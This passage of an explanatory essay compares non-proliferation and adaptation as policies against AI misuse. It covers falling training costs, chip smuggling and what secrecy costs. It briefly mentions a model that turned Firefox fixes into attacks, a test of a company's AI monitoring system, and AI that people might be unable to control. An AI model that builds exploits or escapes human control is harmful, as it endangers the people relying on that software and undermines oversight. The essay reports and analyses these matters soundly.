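The remaining controls are safeguards on the models that companies serve, such as filters and identity checks. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access than an anonymous customer. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm.

These safeguards work only while the weights stay secret. The ban on publication would need China's agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-interest. An agreement is therefore conceivable, but it would require most leading Chinese developers to stop publishing their best models.

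### The case for adapting instead

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should reject non-proliferation. It compares AI with earlier technologies, such as electricity, that took a long time to change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could enforce non-proliferation, because the techniques are widely known and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They also argue that as training gets cheaper, officials would have to monitor more data centres and adopt increasingly draconian measures.

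They write that many organisations share their complete code, data and methods, but this premise is weaker at the frontier because the leading companies do not. They also write that the cost of training is insignificant for a state, but a state with plenty of money may still be unable to buy enough chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that non-proliferation makes society more fragile. If a few companies supplied the models behind most software, an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that used it, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a government that relied on secrecy would be unprepared if the weights leaked. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for software makers who use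 AI to find flaws in their own products. To prevent bioterrorism, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which an attacker needs whatever the source of the instructions.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts more of the case for non-proliferation. She agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society cannot reliably prevent them today, but she thinks dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments could help power companies secure their networks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying a model's spread or forecasting its dangers sooner.

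In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on what companies develop and release, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

The benefit of a delay depends on when people start to prepare. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, and criminals will have the necessary model in six. If the hospitals start now, they will be exposed for 12 months, and each extra month of delay shortens that by a month. If they wait until criminals have the model, they will be exposed for 18 months no matter how long the delay was.

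Adaptation therefore needs action from many organisations, some of them poor and slow. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. They say restricting a few companies is more tempting because a president can do it without Congress.

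### How fast a dangerous capability gets cheaper

Toner distinguishes between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching last year's best model costs less. Efforts to prevent misuse have to deal with the fixed level, because a model that can help someone make a known virus remains dangerous after better models appear.

If the cost of training to a fixed level falls by a factor of g each year, the time T for it to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

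T = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g

If the cost falls threefold a year, a drop from $100 million to $1 million (C₀/C₁ = 100) takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, the same drop takes about 2.6 years.

| A $100 million model costs | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | after 2.1 years | after 1.3 years |
| $1 million | after 4.2 years | after 2.6 years |
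| $100,000 | after 6.3 years | after 3.9 years |

Both rates are within the range of published estimates for better methods alone, and cheaper chips add to the effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

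Toner illustrates the consequence by imagining a nuclear history in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The table applies to developers who train their own models from scratch. Most people get a capability much sooner, when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, which has recently taken four to eight months on average. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that non-proliferation can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. This is fair as long as developers may publish what they like. If all of them withheld the most dangerous models, a group with $1 million might have to wait years. That longer delay is the main benefit that the ban proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues could bring, but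 a single developer or thief could end it by putting one model online.

### Leaders gain from the same efficiency

Better methods and cheaper chips also help the developers that are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer invests in computing power:

p = f(i)

As efficiency improves, a developer needs less money to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but the same investment also buys better performance (the performance effect). Suppose a leader always spends $100 million on a model and a follower always spends $1 million, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls threefold a year. The follower's models will keep improving, but they will always match what the leader could build 4.2 years earlier.

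In practice the leaders have also spent more. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million in computing costs for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders also share less. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4.

If dangerous capabilities usually appear first in the most expensive models, governments can look for them at a few companies. Those companies can also use their better models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

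A lead is less useful once a field reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing, and followers have caught up. Similarly, a model that can guide a novice through making a virus is dangerous even if the leaders' models know far more biology. Better models may not help defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

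Small developers may also be the first to develop some dangerous capabilities, since specialised models can need far less compute than general ones. The protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Even where a defence is possible, people remain exposed until they install it, as with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into attacks. Toner accepts using leading models for defence as one part of adaptation, but doesn't think it can replace the rest.

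### Can governments still count the chips?

Governments can count chips in principle, but they have lost track of many. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, roughly a third of China's. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

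Inspections have failed partly because salespeople often carry them out. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave inspections to local staff, who have a reason to keep selling. In one case, smugglers allegedly showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Once the chips are in China, vendors can sell them legally. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that had acquired restricted chips directly.

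Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which 80,000 Hours considers their biggest source of American computing power. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

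The US government itself approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The chips included Nvidia's H200, which is at least as powerful as the H100, so the approved shipments may exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to 2025. Far fewer chips may have been delivered, because Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200.

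In mid-November 2026 the government tightened the rules. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and overseas data centres with customers in countries such as China must identify who uses their machines. Nvidia says it will require some foreign data centres to use a tool that checks its chips' location, although Reuters reports that the company has opposed a law requiring such checks. It is too early to know how well the new rules work. But after Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, 80,000 Hours reports. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, but enforcement affected the smugglers' preferred route.

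Large clusters are still hard to hide or replace. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chip controls can therefore slow a state that wants to train leading models, even if some chips are smuggled. They can do little to keep a terrorist group from running a model it has downloaded. The group might need only one machine with eight H100s, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power equals that of more than 80,000 such machines.

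Toner makes the same distinction. She considers export controls useless for keeping eight chips out of someone's basement but realistic for limiting who can assemble hundreds of thousands. Her view is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose chip controls mainly against rogue actors. They could reply that a terrorist group still needs a large cluster to train a leading model, but few groups would bother if they could download one. American officials have not settled which purpose the existing controls serve, and Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little agreement" about their goal.

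### What secrecy costs

Strict security slows research and may drive away foreign staff. Nevo suggests limiting the strictest restrictions to the few people who work directly with the most dangerous weights. That would reduce both problems, but it would work less well for protecting research ideas, because more people need to know them. People who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome slower research, unless it lets careless companies overtake careful ones.

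Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that when only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. Companies could give outsiders structured access, which lets them test a model without taking a copy. This worked in METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring system. But the company chooses the testers and can end their access, whereas anyone, including the company's critics, can examine a published model.

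Companies may also share fewer of their safety results, although they could publish many without publishing the model. Pilz and colleagues want governments to create channels for leading developers to report dangerous capabilities. This would warn officials, but academics and smaller developers would learn nothing unless someone passed the findings on.

Concentrated control is the hardest of these drawbacks to limit, because a government needs power over AI companies to enforce non-proliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such powers would have to keep growing. They ask supporters what limit they would set, and whether it would let officials approve every new model or restrict where researchers may travel. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models gives this worry some basis, since officials cut off every foreign user without publishing their evidence.

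Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to a government licence for each model because safety practices change too fast for officials to keep up. Liability limits officials' discretion, but a company that might have to pay for the damage from an attack may decide never to publish weights.

*How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that dangerous AI will spread unless governments intervene. In the comments, its author accepts that the state would need ultimate control over the most dangerous systems. To prevent abuse, he would divide authority among many people, as governments do with nuclear weapons, so that no small group could act alone. Dividing authority seems easier for weapons that nobody uses than for an AI system that thousands of officials might use every day.

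### Openness on its own terms

Open models would have advantages even if governments could enforce secrecy. A hospital can run them on its own machines without sending patients' records to a company. Researchers can examine their inner workings or adapt them to a language that no company finds profitable. Nobody can switch them off remotely. Narayanan and Kapoor add that open models promote competition and make AI more widely available to people who defend computer systems. They acknowledge that the use of closed models may be easier to monitor.

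Supporters of openness often cite encryption, which the US government tried to restrict. In the late 1970s academic researchers rediscovered methods that the American and British governments had developed in secret a few years earlier. Ordinary computers could not run these methods well until the early 1990s, after which the controls collapsed. Encryption now protects banking, shopping and private messages, so the government's failure left most people better off.

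*How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* draws a more cautious lesson from the history of encryption, which mainly protects people from attack. If cheap computers had made it easier to break codes than to strengthen them, the same spread of knowledge would have been a disaster. The history is good evidence that governments struggle to control software once it becomes cheap to run, but it doesn't show whether the spread of a particular AI capability will do more good than harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, while detailed help with making a virus gives most people no protection.

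### What the two sides agree on and what divides them

The two sides agree on several points. Both take bioterrorism seriously, want developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and support screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help "in the short run". Toner favours delaying the spread of new capabilities. She has found that many people who call for non-proliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she largely supports. On the other side, Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect to keep models from a superpower.

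The biggest disagreement is about open weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would permanently forbid the release of some models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such bans and cautiously favour open releases for now. Whether a ban would do more good than harm depends partly on how long it would last, and so on whether China would join and companies could prevent leaks.

It also depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders. In a later essay they still expected defenders to benefit, but warned that AI may upset the balance and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The case for restriction is stronger in biology, because nobody can repair a human body as quickly as a program. However, an attacker still has to obtain materials and do skilled laboratory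 work, and researchers disagree about how much easier a model makes this.

Another open question is how fast AI will improve. Toner admits that adaptation may fail if several new dangers arrive within a few years. Faster progress would make delay more valuable, because there would be less time to prepare, but also harder to maintain, because a given capability would become cheaper sooner.

The deepest disagreement concerns AI that people might be unable to control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this danger speculative but concede that non-proliferation would be an appealing approach, "possibly even a necessary one", if future AI were superintelligent. Toner excludes the danger from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons but none of living with machines more capable than themselves. Someone who thinks such machines are likely within a few years therefore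 has a reason unrelated to terrorism to restrict AI, and better hospitals and safer software would not remove it.
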